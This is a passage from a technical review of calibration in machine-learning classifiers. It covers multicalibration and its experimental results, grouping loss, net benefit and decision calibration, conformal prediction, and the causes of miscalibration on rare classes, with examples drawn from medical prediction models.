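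The example is persuasive for weather because the difference between the cities is real and nobody caused it, but it is less persuasive when past discrimination produced the difference in base rates. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues accept that a deliberate correction may be right in that case. An operator can keep the calibrated score and adjust the error rates when deciding how to act on it. *Multicalibrated Regression for Downstream Fairness* (2022) gives an efficient way to turn a multicalibrated score into yes/no decisions that meet a chosen fairness constraint, even when groups intersect.

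### Whether large networks need the extra step

If each correction lowers the squared error, a network trained to minimize that error might make the corrections by itself. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) prove in *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* that an idealized network does so. They consider every group that a network with k nodes can identify, and a predictor with n nodes and the lowest possible expected loss for its size. For all but at most (k + 2)/α values of n, the predictor's multicalibration error is no more than √α.

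To prove this, suppose the n-node predictor is miscalibrated and a network with k nodes can identify where. Joining the two networks, with two extra nodes to keep the output between 0 and 1, produces a network with n + k + 2 nodes that corrects the miscalibration and has a lower squared error. So the best achievable error must drop noticeably between n and n + k + 2 nodes. That error is always between 0 and 1, so it can drop by more than α for at most (k + 2)/α values of n.

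The guarantee is weak for small groups because the theorem defines error as the size of the gap times the group's share of the population. The cell of women over 60 had a gap of 0.15 and a 5% share, so its error was only 0.0075. To rule out an error of that size, √α must be below 0.0075. If k is 100, the theorem allows about 1.8 million exceptions, so every network with fewer nodes than that could be an exception.

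The theorem also assumes unlimited training data and computing power, which Błasiok and colleagues call "highly unrealistic". It doesn't cover networks that overfit, as the image networks of 2017 did. Błasiok and colleagues warn against concluding that training alone ensures fairness. Their result still gives developers a reason to check calibration within groups, because a large miscalibrated group means that the model's predictions can be improved.

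### Experiments with and without the extra step

Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024), in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, tested how much multicalibration adds in practice. They used five tabular, two text and two image datasets, and defined 10 to 20 overlapping groups in each, such as "married, over 60". They ran multicalibration algorithms more than 45,000 times and compared the results with uncorrected models and with ordinary recalibration, which uses only the score. The table gives the worst group's calibration error in four of these comparisons, measured with a version of ECE that smooths over neighbouring scores instead of sorting them into bins.

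| Model and task | Uncorrected | Isotonic regression | Algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small neural network, medical survey | 0.086 | 0.089 | 0.104 |
| Naive Bayes, medical survey | 0.287 | 0.122 | 0.104 |
| DistilBERT, online comments | 0.060 | 0.032 | 0.043 |
| ResNet-56, product reviews | 0.094 | 0.078 | 0.047 |

On tabular data, multicalibration usually did not significantly improve small neural networks. It helped models that were already badly calibrated, such as naive Bayes, which treats each input as independent evidence, but isotonic regression often helped those models nearly as much. The main exception was a set of mortgage applications, where multicalibration reduced the worst-group error of neural networks and two other kinds of model by 0.03 to 0.07.

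The evidence for the extra step is clearer for text and images. The algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues reduced the worst-group error in five of six cases, most of all for a Vision Transformer that classified images of lymph-node tissue, where the error fell from 0.07 to 0.02. Isotonic regression helped in four of the six, and for DistilBERT, a language model, it did better than either multicalibration algorithm. Hansen and colleagues recommend trying such a method first and then checking whether the worst group's error is within an acceptable limit. This is sensible because isotonic regression is fast and has no settings to tune.

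A group can be poorly calibrated even if the algorithms do not improve its calibration. The small neural network in the table had an overall error of 0.024, less than a third of the error in its worst group. Some of that difference may be due to chance, since the survey had only about 10,000 cases and some groups were small. The experiments therefore give better evidence about whether current algorithms improve calibration within groups than about whether it needs improving.

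### Multicalibration at Meta

Meta has used multicalibration on a much larger scale. *MCGRAD* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that Meta runs on hundreds of models, which together make more than a million predictions per second. Developers list the attributes that matter, such as age and country, but do not have to define groups.

The method trains a series of small decision trees to correct the model's predictions. The trees use the attributes and the model's own score as inputs, so a branch can isolate a group such as people over 60 in Canada with scores between 0.2 and 0.3. Corrections can create new errors, so the method trains another set of trees on the corrected scores and repeats this while log loss on held-out cases keeps falling. On four of the larger test datasets, it ran for 20 to 35 rounds. If the first round doesn't help, the method leaves the original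 model unchanged.

Tax and colleagues tested their method on 11 public datasets, starting each time from logistic regression, a simple model that adds up weighted inputs. They searched a large set of automatically generated groups for the one with the strongest statistical evidence of miscalibration. Their method weakened that evidence by 56% on average, compared with 10% for isotonic regression and 1% for the algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues. On a short list of groups named in advance, the reductions were 54%, 16% and 36%, respectively. A competing tree-based method that was given the groups to protect achieved 51%.

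Tax and colleagues say their results contradict the finding that isotonic regression is often competitive. Differences between the tests may explain much of the disagreement. Logistic regression misses many interactions between inputs, which leaves many errors for decision trees to correct. The largest dataset Tax and colleagues used also had 3.2 million cases, while the largest tables Hansen and colleagues used had 200,000. On the medical survey, which had 11,079 cases, the new method reduced the evidence of miscalibration by only 3%.

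The method also significantly outperformed Platt scaling in 24 of 27 online comparisons on live models at Meta, even though those models were already built from decision trees. In a separate evaluation of 120 live Meta models, ECE improved for 86% of them and log loss for 89%. The median change in ECE was a 54% reduction. These results are good evidence that the corrections are practical and often improve a model. They are much weaker evidence that the corrections protect small groups, because the results cover only overall performance, not calibration within groups.

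Calibration got worse for some models. At the 90th percentile of the changes, ECE rose by 8% in the first evaluation and by 26% in a second evaluation of 65 models. Tax and colleagues inspected some of the failures and traced most of them to developers' mistakes, such as using training and test data from clearly different populations. A hospital could face the same problem without anyone making a mistake, if its patients differ from those in the training data.

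### What multicalibration costs

Someone still has to choose the groups or attributes. Tax and colleagues found that many engineers at Meta struggled to define groups and had little guidance. Listing attributes is easier, but it cannot protect a group that the inputs do not identify. If a dataset contains no record of race and nothing that stands in for it, the algorithm cannot find an error that affects one race. Methods that search for miscalibrated regions that nobody has defined in advance have the same limit.

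Small groups also leave little data at each score level. Hansen and colleagues used only groups with more than 0.5% of the cases, because the algorithms tend to fit chance patterns in smaller ones. In a dataset of 10,000 cases, a group of that size has 50 members, or about five at each of ten score levels. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove a bound on the number of labelled cases needed that grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups. But halving the tolerance multiplies the bound by about 45, and halving the size of the smallest group nearly triples it.

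Cases set aside for calibration are not available for training. For neural networks on the mortgage data, Hansen and colleagues got the lowest worst-group error by holding out 40% of the training cases, and the highest accuracy by holding out 10%. Accuracy was about two percentage points lower with the 40% holdout. Reusing the training cases for calibration avoids this choice, but on some datasets it made the worst-group error much larger. In the tests by Tax and colleagues, the algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also made models 5% worse on average at ranking positive cases above negative ones. This is consistent with the proof that corrections lower squared error, because the proof assumes enough data to tell a real gap from a chance one.

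Most algorithms also need a correct label for every calibration case, which can be expensive in medicine. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* shows how to work with incomplete labels. Suppose that 10% of a hospital's patients have a disease, and that the hospital has a representative sample of patients confirmed to have it but no diagnosis for anyone else. If 9% of the confirmed patients fall in a certain cell, then patients who have the disease and belong to that cell make up 0.9% of all patients. If the cell holds 3% of all patients, its disease rate is 30%, which the hospital can compare with the average prediction for the cell. The calculation requires the overall disease rate, and an error in that rate would carry over to every cell.

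Hansen and colleagues tested only yes/no outcomes, as did Tax and colleagues. Hansen and colleagues note that the data needed for full multiclass multicalibration usually grows exponentially with the number of classes. A developer of a scan classifier with 20 diagnoses could avoid much of this data requirement by multicalibrating only the probability of the most dangerous diagnosis, which is a yes/no problem. The probabilities of the other 19 diagnoses would then have no multicalibration guarantee.

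## The case for judging decisions rather than calibration

Some researchers think calibration is the wrong test, even within groups. A doctor who reads a score of 70% is treating one patient, whose own risk may be far from the average for everyone with that score. Dividing patients into finer groups shrinks these differences, but the data run out long before the differences disappear. These researchers would judge a system by the decisions it supports, or by a guarantee on its outputs that holds even if its confidence scores are poor.

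### What a calibrated score can hide

Suppose a network gives 1,000 cases a score of 0.7. Half have a true probability of 0.9, meaning that the event occurs in 90% of cases with the same inputs, and half have a true probability of 0.5. The score is calibrated because the event occurs in 700 of the 1,000 cases. Its expected Brier score, on the 0-to-1 scale, is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. A model that gave the true probabilities would score 0.09 on the first half and 0.25 on the second, or 0.17 on average. The difference of 0.04, called the grouping loss, equals the variance of the true probabilities among cases with the same score, here 0.2².

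Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond Calibration*, use a split that holds for any proper score:

expected loss = calibration loss + grouping loss + irreducible loss

Calibration loss comes from the calibration gap, and grouping loss comes from the difference between the observed frequency and each case's true probability. Irreducible loss comes from randomness and would remain even if the model gave each case its true probability. If the network had scored the 1,000 cases at 0.8, these losses would be 0.01, 0.04 and 0.17. Recalibration would move the score to 0.7 and remove only the calibration loss of 0.01.

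High accuracy does not rule out grouping loss either. A yes/no classifier can be calibrated and as accurate as possible even if every score differs from the true probability, as long as both fall on the same side of 50% in each case.

### Finding grouping loss in trained networks

Nobody can observe a true probability, since each case has only one outcome. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux instead estimate a lower bound on the grouping loss:

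1. Sort labelled cases into bins of similar confidence.
2. Within each bin, use some of the cases to fit a small decision tree that divides them into regions with different outcome rates. The tree's inputs are the values in the network's second-to-last layer.
3. Measure the outcome rate in each region on the remaining cases.
4. Calculate the variance between regions, then subtract the amounts expected from chance and from grouping slightly different scores in one bin.

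If the tree divided the cases scored 0.7 into equal regions with rates of 0.8 and 0.6, the estimate would be 0.01, a quarter of the real loss. The estimate misses differences within a region, so a low value does not show that a network has no grouping loss. The correction for chance also matters, because with 30 cases in each of two regions and a true rate of 70% in both, chance alone would produce an apparent loss of about 0.0035.

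The 2022 study applied this method to 15 image networks trained on ImageNet. Most had substantial grouping loss on ImageNet-R, which has 30,000 paintings, toys, tattoos and other renditions of familiar objects. Isotonic regression calibrated one of them, a small ConvNeXt, but left it strongly overconfident on one set of images and underconfident on another. The two sets seemed to differ in realism or in the kind of rendition. Results were similar on corrupted photographs, but the researchers detected little or no loss on ordinary ImageNet images. They also trained BART, a language model, to recognize five topics. They detected grouping loss on five unseen topics but none on the familiar ones.

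These results support looking beyond average calibration mainly when inputs differ from the training data. For familiar inputs, they give little reason to abandon ordinary recalibration, although a better way of dividing the cases might reveal more.

### When hidden differences change a decision

Grouping loss does no harm if everyone with the same score should get the same treatment anyway. In the example above, a doctor who treats at any risk over 40% should treat both halves. But if a needless treatment does 7 units of harm and a missed case does 3, the right threshold is 70%. Treating everyone with a score of 0.7 then does an average of 2.1 units of harm per case, and so does treating no one. A doctor who knew the true probabilities would treat only the half at 0.9, for an average of 1.1, so grouping loss nearly doubles the harm at this threshold.

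In *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025) prove bounds on this avoidable cost. When a calibrated score equals the threshold, the avoidable cost per case lies between G and ½√G, where G is the grouping loss and the cost is measured as a fraction of the combined cost of one needless treatment and one missed case. For G = 0.04, the bounds are 0.04 and 0.10. The example reaches the upper bound because its avoidable cost is 1 unit, a tenth of the combined cost of 10. Both bounds shrink as the score moves away from the threshold.

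The same paper proves that calibrated probabilities, combined with the right threshold, give the best decisions possible from the score alone. Calibration therefore remains useful, but its value depends on the threshold. The experiments used six pretrained language models to detect hate speech in 14 datasets, with 11 thresholds between 1% and 99%. An estimate of how much miscalibration harmed decisions at the chosen threshold explained 88% of the variation in how much isotonic regression improved them. ECE, which also counts errors far from the threshold, predicted the improvement very poorly.

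More elaborate recalibration methods did no better than isotonic regression. Training the model's last layer further did better, and so did training a second model on its outputs. The estimated grouping loss near the threshold explained about half the variation in the extra gain, while ECE, the Brier score and AUC each explained at most a tenth. Perez-Lebel and colleagues also tried a form of multicalibration that corrects the score separately in each region, which gained less than further training but took much less computation. Judging by decisions can therefore still lead to calibrating within groups, with the threshold determining which groups are worth the effort.

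### Net benefit

Medical researchers often compare decisions by net benefit, which counts patients correctly selected for an intervention and subtracts a penalty for those selected needlessly:

net benefit = TP/N − FP/N × t/(1 − t)

TP is the number of selected patients who have the disease, FP is the number of selected patients who do not, and N is the total number of patients. The threshold t is the lowest risk at which a doctor or patient would choose the intervention. Someone who would accept up to nine needless operations for each necessary one has a threshold of 10%, so each needless operation counts one-ninth as much as a necessary one. Researchers compare the model's net benefit with that of treating everyone and that of treating no one, which is zero.

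*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) examines ADNEX, a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. In a test on 894 women, 23% more had cancer than the model predicted. The table shows who would be selected for advanced surgery at a 10% threshold, before and after recalibration.

| | Original model | Recalibrated model | Advanced surgery for all |
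|---|---|---|---|
| Women with cancer selected | 414 | 427 | 434 |
| Women without cancer selected | 164 | 269 | 460 |
| ECE | 0.091 | 0.017 | – |
| Net benefit | 0.443 | 0.444 | 0.428 |

Recalibration cut ECE by four-fifths but hardly changed the net benefit. It moved 118 more women above the threshold, 13 with cancer and 105 without. If one necessary operation justifies nine needless ones, the 13 extra cancers justify 117 needless operations, so the benefit only slightly exceeds the harm of the 105.

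Other models gain far more. *Explainable, modality-adaptive radiomics for MGMT methylation prediction in high-grade glioma*, a study of brain tumours, reports that Platt scaling raised net benefit from 0.143 to 0.264 at a threshold of 57.5%. Neither result could have been predicted from ECE alone.

Net benefit can also show that a model is not worth using. Vickers, Van Claster and colleagues (2023), in *Decision curve analysis*, describe two models for deciding which men need a prostate biopsy. One ranked patients better, with an AUC of 0.67 against 0.61, but was somewhat miscalibrated. The comparison hardly mattered, because neither model did better than a biopsy for every man with a raised blood marker unless the threshold was above 30%, and few men would accept that much risk before having a biopsy. Even a recalibrated model may not be useful. *External validation and logistic recalibration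 of POSSUM and P-POSSUM* reports that a recalibrated model of complications after liver surgery had no higher net benefit than treating everyone at any threshold from 5% to 50%.

Measuring net benefit precisely can take a lot of data. Vickers and colleagues describe a hypothetical study of 600 patients in which a biopsy model's net benefit at the 10% threshold is 0.01 higher than that of biopsying everyone. This is equivalent to sparing 9 in 100 patients a biopsy without missing any more cancers. The study would need to be four or five times larger to have a reasonable chance of showing a statistically significant advantage. Vickers and colleagues would use the model anyway, because a doctor has to choose something and should choose the option with the highest estimated net benefit. They would also collect more data if substantial harm remained possible. Their argument is convincing when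 the calculation includes all the important harms, but less so for a new system that may fail in ways the calculation leaves out.

Net benefit is also an average over patients, so a hospital that looks only at the overall figure can miss differences between groups. In *Deep Learning Estimation of Forced Expiratory Volume in One Second/Forced Vital Capacity*, Nashnoush, D'Couto and colleagues (2026) trained a network to detect obstructed airflow in the lungs from chest X-rays. The network had a clear net benefit at thresholds from about 27% to 86%, but at the study's standard cutoff it detected only 43% of the cases among Asian patients, compared with 75% among White patients. The researchers inferred ethnicity from surnames, so some patients may be in the wrong group, and unequal detection rates do not prove unequal calibration.

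### Decision calibration

Net benefit evaluates one yes/no decision at a time, but a company may sell the same classifier to hospitals with different treatments and costs. Full multiclass calibration would serve them all, but checking it usually takes too much data. *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (Zhao, Kim and colleagues, 2021) proposes decision calibration, which requires predictions to be right only as far as they affect a specified set of decisions.

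A decision here has a list of possible actions and a table giving the loss from each action for each true class. For every loss table in the set, and every rule that would be optimal under some table in the set, decision calibration requires

average loss calculated from the predicted probabilities = average loss that occurs

A hospital whose loss table is in the set can therefore calculate its average loss in advance, and it cannot lower that loss by switching to the decision rule suited to another table in the set.

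Top-prediction calibration is exactly what a decision-maker needs in a special case, the simple deferral problem. The options there are to name a class or answer "I don't know", every wrong answer incurs the same loss, and every "I don't know" incurs a fixed loss. These conditions do not hold in a clinic where missing a melanoma is worse than removing a harmless mole.

The earlier skin-lesion classifier shows the difference. It answers "mole" 500 times and is right 96% of the time, and it answers "melanoma" 500 times and is right 84% of the time, always with 90% confidence. A clinic that trusts the scores expects 50 missed melanomas and 50 needless removals, but gets 20 and 80. If each error counts as a loss of 1, the expected and actual losses are both 100. If a missed melanoma counts as a loss of 5 instead, the expected loss is 300 and the actual loss is 180. Swapping the two accuracies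 would raise that actual loss to 420. The classifier passes the top-prediction test in all cases.

Zhao and colleagues correct such errors iteratively, with a method adapted from multicalibration. Their algorithm considers ways to divide the possible lists of probabilities into parts, one for each action, and searches for the division with the largest average errors. It then shifts the predictions in each part by that part's average error and repeats the search. The amount of data required grows only polynomially with the number of classes and actions.

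Tests of decision calibration on photographs of seven kinds of skin lesion used 500 randomly generated loss tables, each with three actions. About five corrections were enough to reduce the gap between expected and actual loss, and by more than an existing multiclass recalibration method did. The actual loss fell only slightly. The method also helped with the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, though less. These results are stronger evidence that decision calibration helps hospitals estimate the losses from their decisions than that it makes the decisions much better.

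*On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) shows that decision calibration is computationally inefficient even with two actions, so practical versions rely on approximate searches. Zhao and colleagues warn that their guarantee applies to the average over a population and not to any individual patient.

If the set of decisions is unrestricted, decision calibration is the same as ordinary calibration. For yes/no outcomes, *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026) states the connection in terms of swap regret, the amount a decision-maker loses by not consistently replacing one action with another. Scores are perfectly calibrated if and only if nobody who relies on them alone has any swap regret, whatever the decision. Calibration decision loss is the largest swap regret over all decisions with bounded stakes. It has a clear practical meaning, but *Calibration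 through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) notes that, like ECE, it requires many samples to estimate and can jump after a tiny change in the scores.

Suppose a model gives every case a 50% chance of an event, and the event occurs in half of them. If the model instead gave 49.9% to the cases with the event and 50.1% to the rest, anyone using a 50% threshold would get every decision wrong, even though the scores had barely changed. Researchers have proposed measures that are less sensitive to such small changes, but these offer weaker guarantees. Developers who know how people will use a score can avoid much of this difficulty by testing the relevant thresholds, but those who don't know still need something close to full calibration.

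### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces the single answer with a set of labels that contains the true one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. One simple version has three steps:

1. Run the network on held-out labelled cases and record 1 minus the probability it gives each true label.
2. For 99 held-out cases and a target of 90%, sort these numbers and take the 90th smallest as the cutoff.
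3. For a new case, include every label for which 1 minus its probability is no greater than the cutoff.

If the cutoff is 0.80, the set includes every label with a probability of at least 20%. A scan given 60% for a cyst, 25% for healthy tissue and 15% for a tumour would get the set "cyst or healthy".

The proof assumes only that the new case and the held-out cases are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. The new case's number is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. The proof doesn't require the network to be calibrated, or even accurate, but a poor network produces larger sets. In *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data*, the best model's sets had to include an average of 3.24 of the five possible answers to cover about 90% of respondents, compared with 3.74 for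 a model that ignored all information about them.

Like calibration, the chosen rate is an average over cases. In the survey study, 4,591 Americans said what effect they expected AI to have, and coverage was tested in 12 groups defined by ethnicity and education. Over 100 random divisions of the data, the best model's sets contained the true answer 90.5% of the time overall, but group averages ranged from 86.7% to 92.3%. Coverage fell short of 90% in the two groups where the model was most overconfident. It was 88.7% for college-educated Hispanic respondents, for whom the calibration gap was largest, and 89.3% for Black respondents with at most a high-school education, for whom the gap was 9.3 points.

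Overconfidence explains only part of the differences in coverage. College-educated Black respondents had the lowest coverage, 86.7%, but their calibration gap of 5.3 points was in the middle of the range. Black respondents with some college education had a larger gap, 7.8 points, but higher coverage, 92.2%. The model's average confidence in its top answer does not determine how much probability it gives to the true answer when the top answer is wrong.

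A separate cutoff for each group should restore the promised coverage rate within groups, but small groups make the cutoffs unstable. With only about 45 held-out cases per split of the data, the cutoff for college-educated Black respondents raised their coverage to 92.5% and added 0.44 answers to their average set. The average gap between the best- and worst-covered groups within a split grew from 13.5 to 14.7 points. Much of the gap is probably due to chance, since the smallest group had only about 31 people in each test set. Pulling the separate cutoffs towards the shared one reduced the gap to 13.3 points, an improvement too small to distinguish from no change.

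### Where the three positions part

The disagreement between the three positions comes down to four questions.

- **Do the errors concentrate predictably?** If rare classes, certain groups or unfamiliar inputs have larger calibration gaps for known reasons, developers can look for those gaps before anyone is harmed. If the errors are scattered, dividing the data mostly turns up chance differences.
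- **Can anyone measure them with the available data?** A requirement for every group is of little use if the groups at most risk have too few labelled cases to test it.
- **Do corrections carry over to new data?** A fitted temperature, a multicalibrated score and a conformal cutoff all depend on the cases used to fit them, and a new hospital or camera may supply different ones.
- **Does better confidence improve decisions?** Recalibration barely changed the value of the ovarian-cancer model and nearly doubled that of the brain-tumour model. Both calculations assume that people act on the score as the threshold prescribes, which doctors and operators may not do.

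## Why rare classes are miscalibrated

Calibration errors on rare classes have two well-understood causes. One is overfitting, which affects a class more when the network is trained on few examples of it. The other is a difference between the class proportions in the training data and those in deployment. Some remedies address only one cause, and many experiments do not separate their effects.

### How overfitting affects the rare class more

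Lyu, Zhou and Zhong (2025), in *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification*, study a model simple enough to solve. Examples of a rare class scatter around one centre and examples of a common class around the opposite centre, with independent Gaussian (bell-curve) noise in every feature. A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and an intercept, and predicts the rare class if the total, the logit, is positive. Overfitting then works as follows:

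1. If there are many features per training example, some set of weights separates the training classes perfectly, partly by exploiting chance patterns in the noise.
2. Training selects the weights with the widest margin κ, the distance that every training example keeps from the boundary. Training on log loss approaches the same boundary if it runs long enough.
3. The noise in a new case played no part in fitting the weights. Logits of new cases therefore follow ordinary bell curves, and part of each curve lies on the wrong side of the boundary.
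4. The noise in a training example did help to fit the weights. A training example that would otherwise have fallen short of the margin ends up exactly on it.

Measured towards the correct side of the boundary, the distances are

new case: s ± b + noise

training example: max(κ, s ± b + noise)

Here s is the separation the weights achieve on new cases, and b is the intercept. The sign is plus for the rare class and minus for the common one. Since b is negative when the classes are unequal, new rare cases lie closer to the boundary than new common ones.

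Training can give examples only a limited average squared push, and the limit rises with the number of features per example. Pushing rare examples adds little to this average because there are few of them. The equations of Lyu and colleagues imply that the margin is widest when both classes receive the same total push. Training therefore pushes each rare example 85/15 = 5.7 times as far on average as each common one if 15% of examples are rare, and 99 times as far if 1% are.

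Their illustration has 10,000 training examples, 4,000 features and 15% of examples in the rare class. Solving the equations for these settings gives:

| | Rare class | Common class |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples pushed to the margin | 61% | 18% |
| Average push, in standard deviations of the noise | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| Errors on training examples | 0% | 0% |
| Errors on new cases | 25% | 3% |

The training results don't show the difference in the last row. The classifier is right 81% of the time when it predicts the rare class and 96% of the time when it predicts the common one. If training on log loss then raises every confidence to nearly 100%, the calibration gap is about 19 points for rare-class predictions and 4 points for common-class predictions.

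In simulations, Lyu and colleagues found that calibration worsened as the rare class became rarer. They proved this trend for the mean squared error of the probabilities, but not for calibration error itself. Before measuring calibration, they fixed the overall size of the weights and moved the boundary to equalize the two classes' error rates. A case exactly on that boundary gets a score of 50%, although its true probability of belonging to the rare class is only that class's share of the population. Some of the worsening therefore comes from moving the boundary, not from overfitting.

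### From a linear model to deep networks

The last layer of a deep network is usually a linear classifier, and developers often freeze a pretrained network and train only that layer. Lyu and colleagues tested this case with images and text, and trained directly on gene measurements for a third check:

| Data | Features | Training examples | Rare class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gene activity in single blood cells | 2,000 | 953 | 20% |
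| CIFAR-10 photographs, features from a ResNet-18 | 512 | 555 | 10% |
| Film reviews, features from the language model BERT | 768 | 6,377 | 2% |

In all three, training logits clustered at the margin while test logits did not, and the effect was larger for the rare class. This is good evidence that the mechanism operates when a linear layer is trained on fixed features. It does not show how much of a deep network's miscalibration the mechanism explains when the whole network is trained, because imbalance then also affects which features the network learns. The theory is proved only for two classes, though experiments with three classes showed a similar pattern.

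Mor and Carmon (2025), in *An Analytical Model for Overparameterized Learning Under Class Imbalance*, analyze a similar model with any number of classes. They find that noise from common-class examples comes to dominate the weights for rare classes. Giving rare examples more weight in the loss has little effect once a network fits all its training data, but adjusting the logits by class can help. Their conclusions held fairly well for a nonlinear classifier on imbalanced image sets, and less cleanly when they fine-tuned CLIP, a pretrained image network. They measured errors, not calibration, so their results are better evidence for the overfitting account than for any particular calibration gap.

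### Training on the wrong proportions

Developers often balance their training data so that a network sees as many sick patients as healthy ones. Even without overfitting, its scores will then be too high wherever the disease is rare. By Bayes' rule, the odds of disease given an image x are

P(disease | x) / P(healthy | x) = [P(x | disease) / P(x | healthy)] × [π / (1 − π)]

where π is the share of patients with the disease. If sick and healthy patients look the same in training as in use, only the last factor changes, so

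odds in use = odds in training × [π_use / (1 − π_use)] ÷ [π_train / (1 − π_train)]

A model trained on balanced classes might give a score of 0.80 for a condition that affects 2% of cases in use. This score corresponds to odds of 0.80/0.20 = 4. The odds before seeing the image are 1 in training but 0.02/0.98 = 0.0204 in use, so the corrected odds are 4 × 0.0204 = 0.082, a probability of about 0.08. Of 1,000 patients with this score, about 75 have the condition, not the 800 the score would imply. The same correction changes 0.50 to 0.02 and 0.99 to 0.67.

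Temperature scaling can't make this correction because it leaves a score of 0.50 at 0.50 whatever the temperature, while the formula subtracts 3.89 from every logit. With more than two classes, *Adapting Classifiers To Changing Class Priors During Deployment* (2023) multiplies each class's probability by its estimated share in use divided by its share in training. The results then need rescaling to add up to one.

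Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023), in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, tested a version of this correction on 30 medical image tasks. They calibrated networks on one set of class proportions and tested them on others, with the largest class up to ten times the size of the smallest. Calibration error grew with the mismatch, even with temperature scaling. Adding a constant for each class and weighting the calibration cases by the expected proportions kept the error close to zero and lowered the average loss from decisions by 25% compared with no recalibration. The method requires an estimate of how common each class is at the new hospital, but no labelled cases from it.

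The corrected score depends on that estimate. If the condition affects 4% of patients instead of 2%, the score of 0.80 should become 0.14. The formula also fails if the sick patients differ from those in the training data, for example because a screening programme finds disease at an earlier stage than the training images show.

### Does balancing help enough to justify the damage?

Developers usually balance classes to detect more rare cases, but several studies suggest that balancing distorts risk scores without helping models rank patients better. *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* found this for logistic regression, with risk overestimated more when the event was rarer. Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping the Balance*, retrained models on ten clinical datasets covering 605,842 patients. They equalized the classes by discarding common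 cases, duplicating rare ones or creating artificial rare ones with SMOTE. None of these methods improved AUC overall, and Brier scores rose by 0.029 to 0.080. To catch more rare cases, developers can usually lower the decision threshold instead.

How much balancing harms calibration depends on the method. Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, compared methods on five datasets using models built from decision trees. Average ECE was 0.052 without balancing, 0.061 with SMOTE and 0.186 after discarding common cases. On a dataset with 70 common cases for each rare one, discarding raised ECE from 0.008 to 0.395. Liu attributes this increase mainly to the tiny training set, because a model trained on a random sample of about 50 cases did just as badly. But that sample was also balanced, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of too little data from that of the wrong proportions.

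Platt scaling reduced the ECE of the SMOTE models to 0.021. The odds formula did not work for them because artificial cases change what the rare class looks like as well as how common it is. However, *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026), a review of the method, describes simulations by Carriero and colleagues in which recalibration could not always correct the miscalibration. Keeping the original class proportions is the safer default for a risk score.

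Even a well-calibrated detector will raise many false alarms when disease is rare. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) reports a competition to detect early cancer in the oesophagus. About 5% of the training images showed cancer, but the evaluation used 100 normal images for every abnormal one, and most of the 11 teams had a low proportion of correct alarms. Suppose a detector catches 90% of abnormal images and wrongly flags 5% of normal ones. About 49% of its alarms would be correct at the training proportions, but only 15% in the evaluation. If it still assigned those alarms 49% confidence, it would be badly miscalibrated, though an accurate score of 15% might still help a doctor.

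### What long-tailed benchmarks measure

Researchers often study rare classes with long-tailed datasets, in which a few classes have many training examples and many classes have few. Chakraborty, Fillioux and colleagues (2026), in *Quantile-Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration*, used CIFAR-100-LT, a long-tailed version of CIFAR-100. The imbalance ratio, which is the size of the largest class divided by the size of the smallest, is 10 in their mild version and 100 in their extreme version. The table gives ECE in percent.

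| Network and training data | Uncorrected | One temperature | Isotonic regression | Their method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, balanced | 8.62 | 5.32 | 3.08 | 2.56 |
| ResNet-50, mild imbalance | 19.53 | 19.23 | 5.37 | 3.76 |
| ResNet-50, extreme imbalance | 48.64 | 44.27 | 27.20 | 5.06 |
| ViT-B, balanced | 10.79 | 9.43 | 4.67 | 2.26 |
| ViT-B, mild imbalance | 24.12 | 24.18 | 5.24 | 3.50 |
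| ViT-B, extreme imbalance | 52.51 | 49.15 | 33.82 | 8.37 |

Across the five networks, uncorrected ECE was 19% to 24% with mild imbalance and 46% to 53% with extreme imbalance. The method in the last column sets each prediction's temperature based on where its confidence ranks among the calibration cases.

A single temperature helped surprisingly little, given that one temperature can usually bring average confidence close to accuracy when calibration and test cases come from the same source. Chakraborty and colleagues describe their calibration set as highly skewed. If their test images were balanced, as is common with this benchmark, the large errors reflect the change in class proportions between the two sets as well as overfitting. The reported drop in ECE from 44% to 5% also needs replication, because it is hard to see why one extra parameter, fitted to the same skewed data, would produce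 it.

Changing the test proportions can even reverse which class appears overconfident. The linear classifier from the earlier illustration would produce these results on two test sets:

| New cases | Accuracy overall | Accuracy when it predicts the rare class | Accuracy when it predicts the common class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% rare, as in training | 94% | 81% | 96% |
| 50% rare | 86% | 96% | 79% |

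If recalibration sets every confidence to the overall accuracy, rare-class predictions are overconfident by 13 points on the first test set. On the second, they are underconfident by 10 points, and the common-class predictions are overconfident instead.

This may explain why published findings seem to conflict. *Calibrate* (2022), which presents a tool for inspecting probabilities, shows that predictions for rare classes become more overconfident as imbalance grows, while those for the common class stay well calibrated. In *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026), Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues report that after temperature scaling, predictions were underconfident for rare classes and overconfident for common ones. They trained on a long-tailed version of CIFAR-10 but tested on a balanced set. The direction of error in such a benchmark may not match that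 in a hospital where disease is rare.

### Why overall ECE misses the problem

Errors on different classes can cancel within a bin, just as errors on different groups can, so recalibrating to the overall accuracy gives an ECE of zero in both rows of the last table. Even when errors don't cancel, common classes get most of the weight in ECE because they supply most of the cases.

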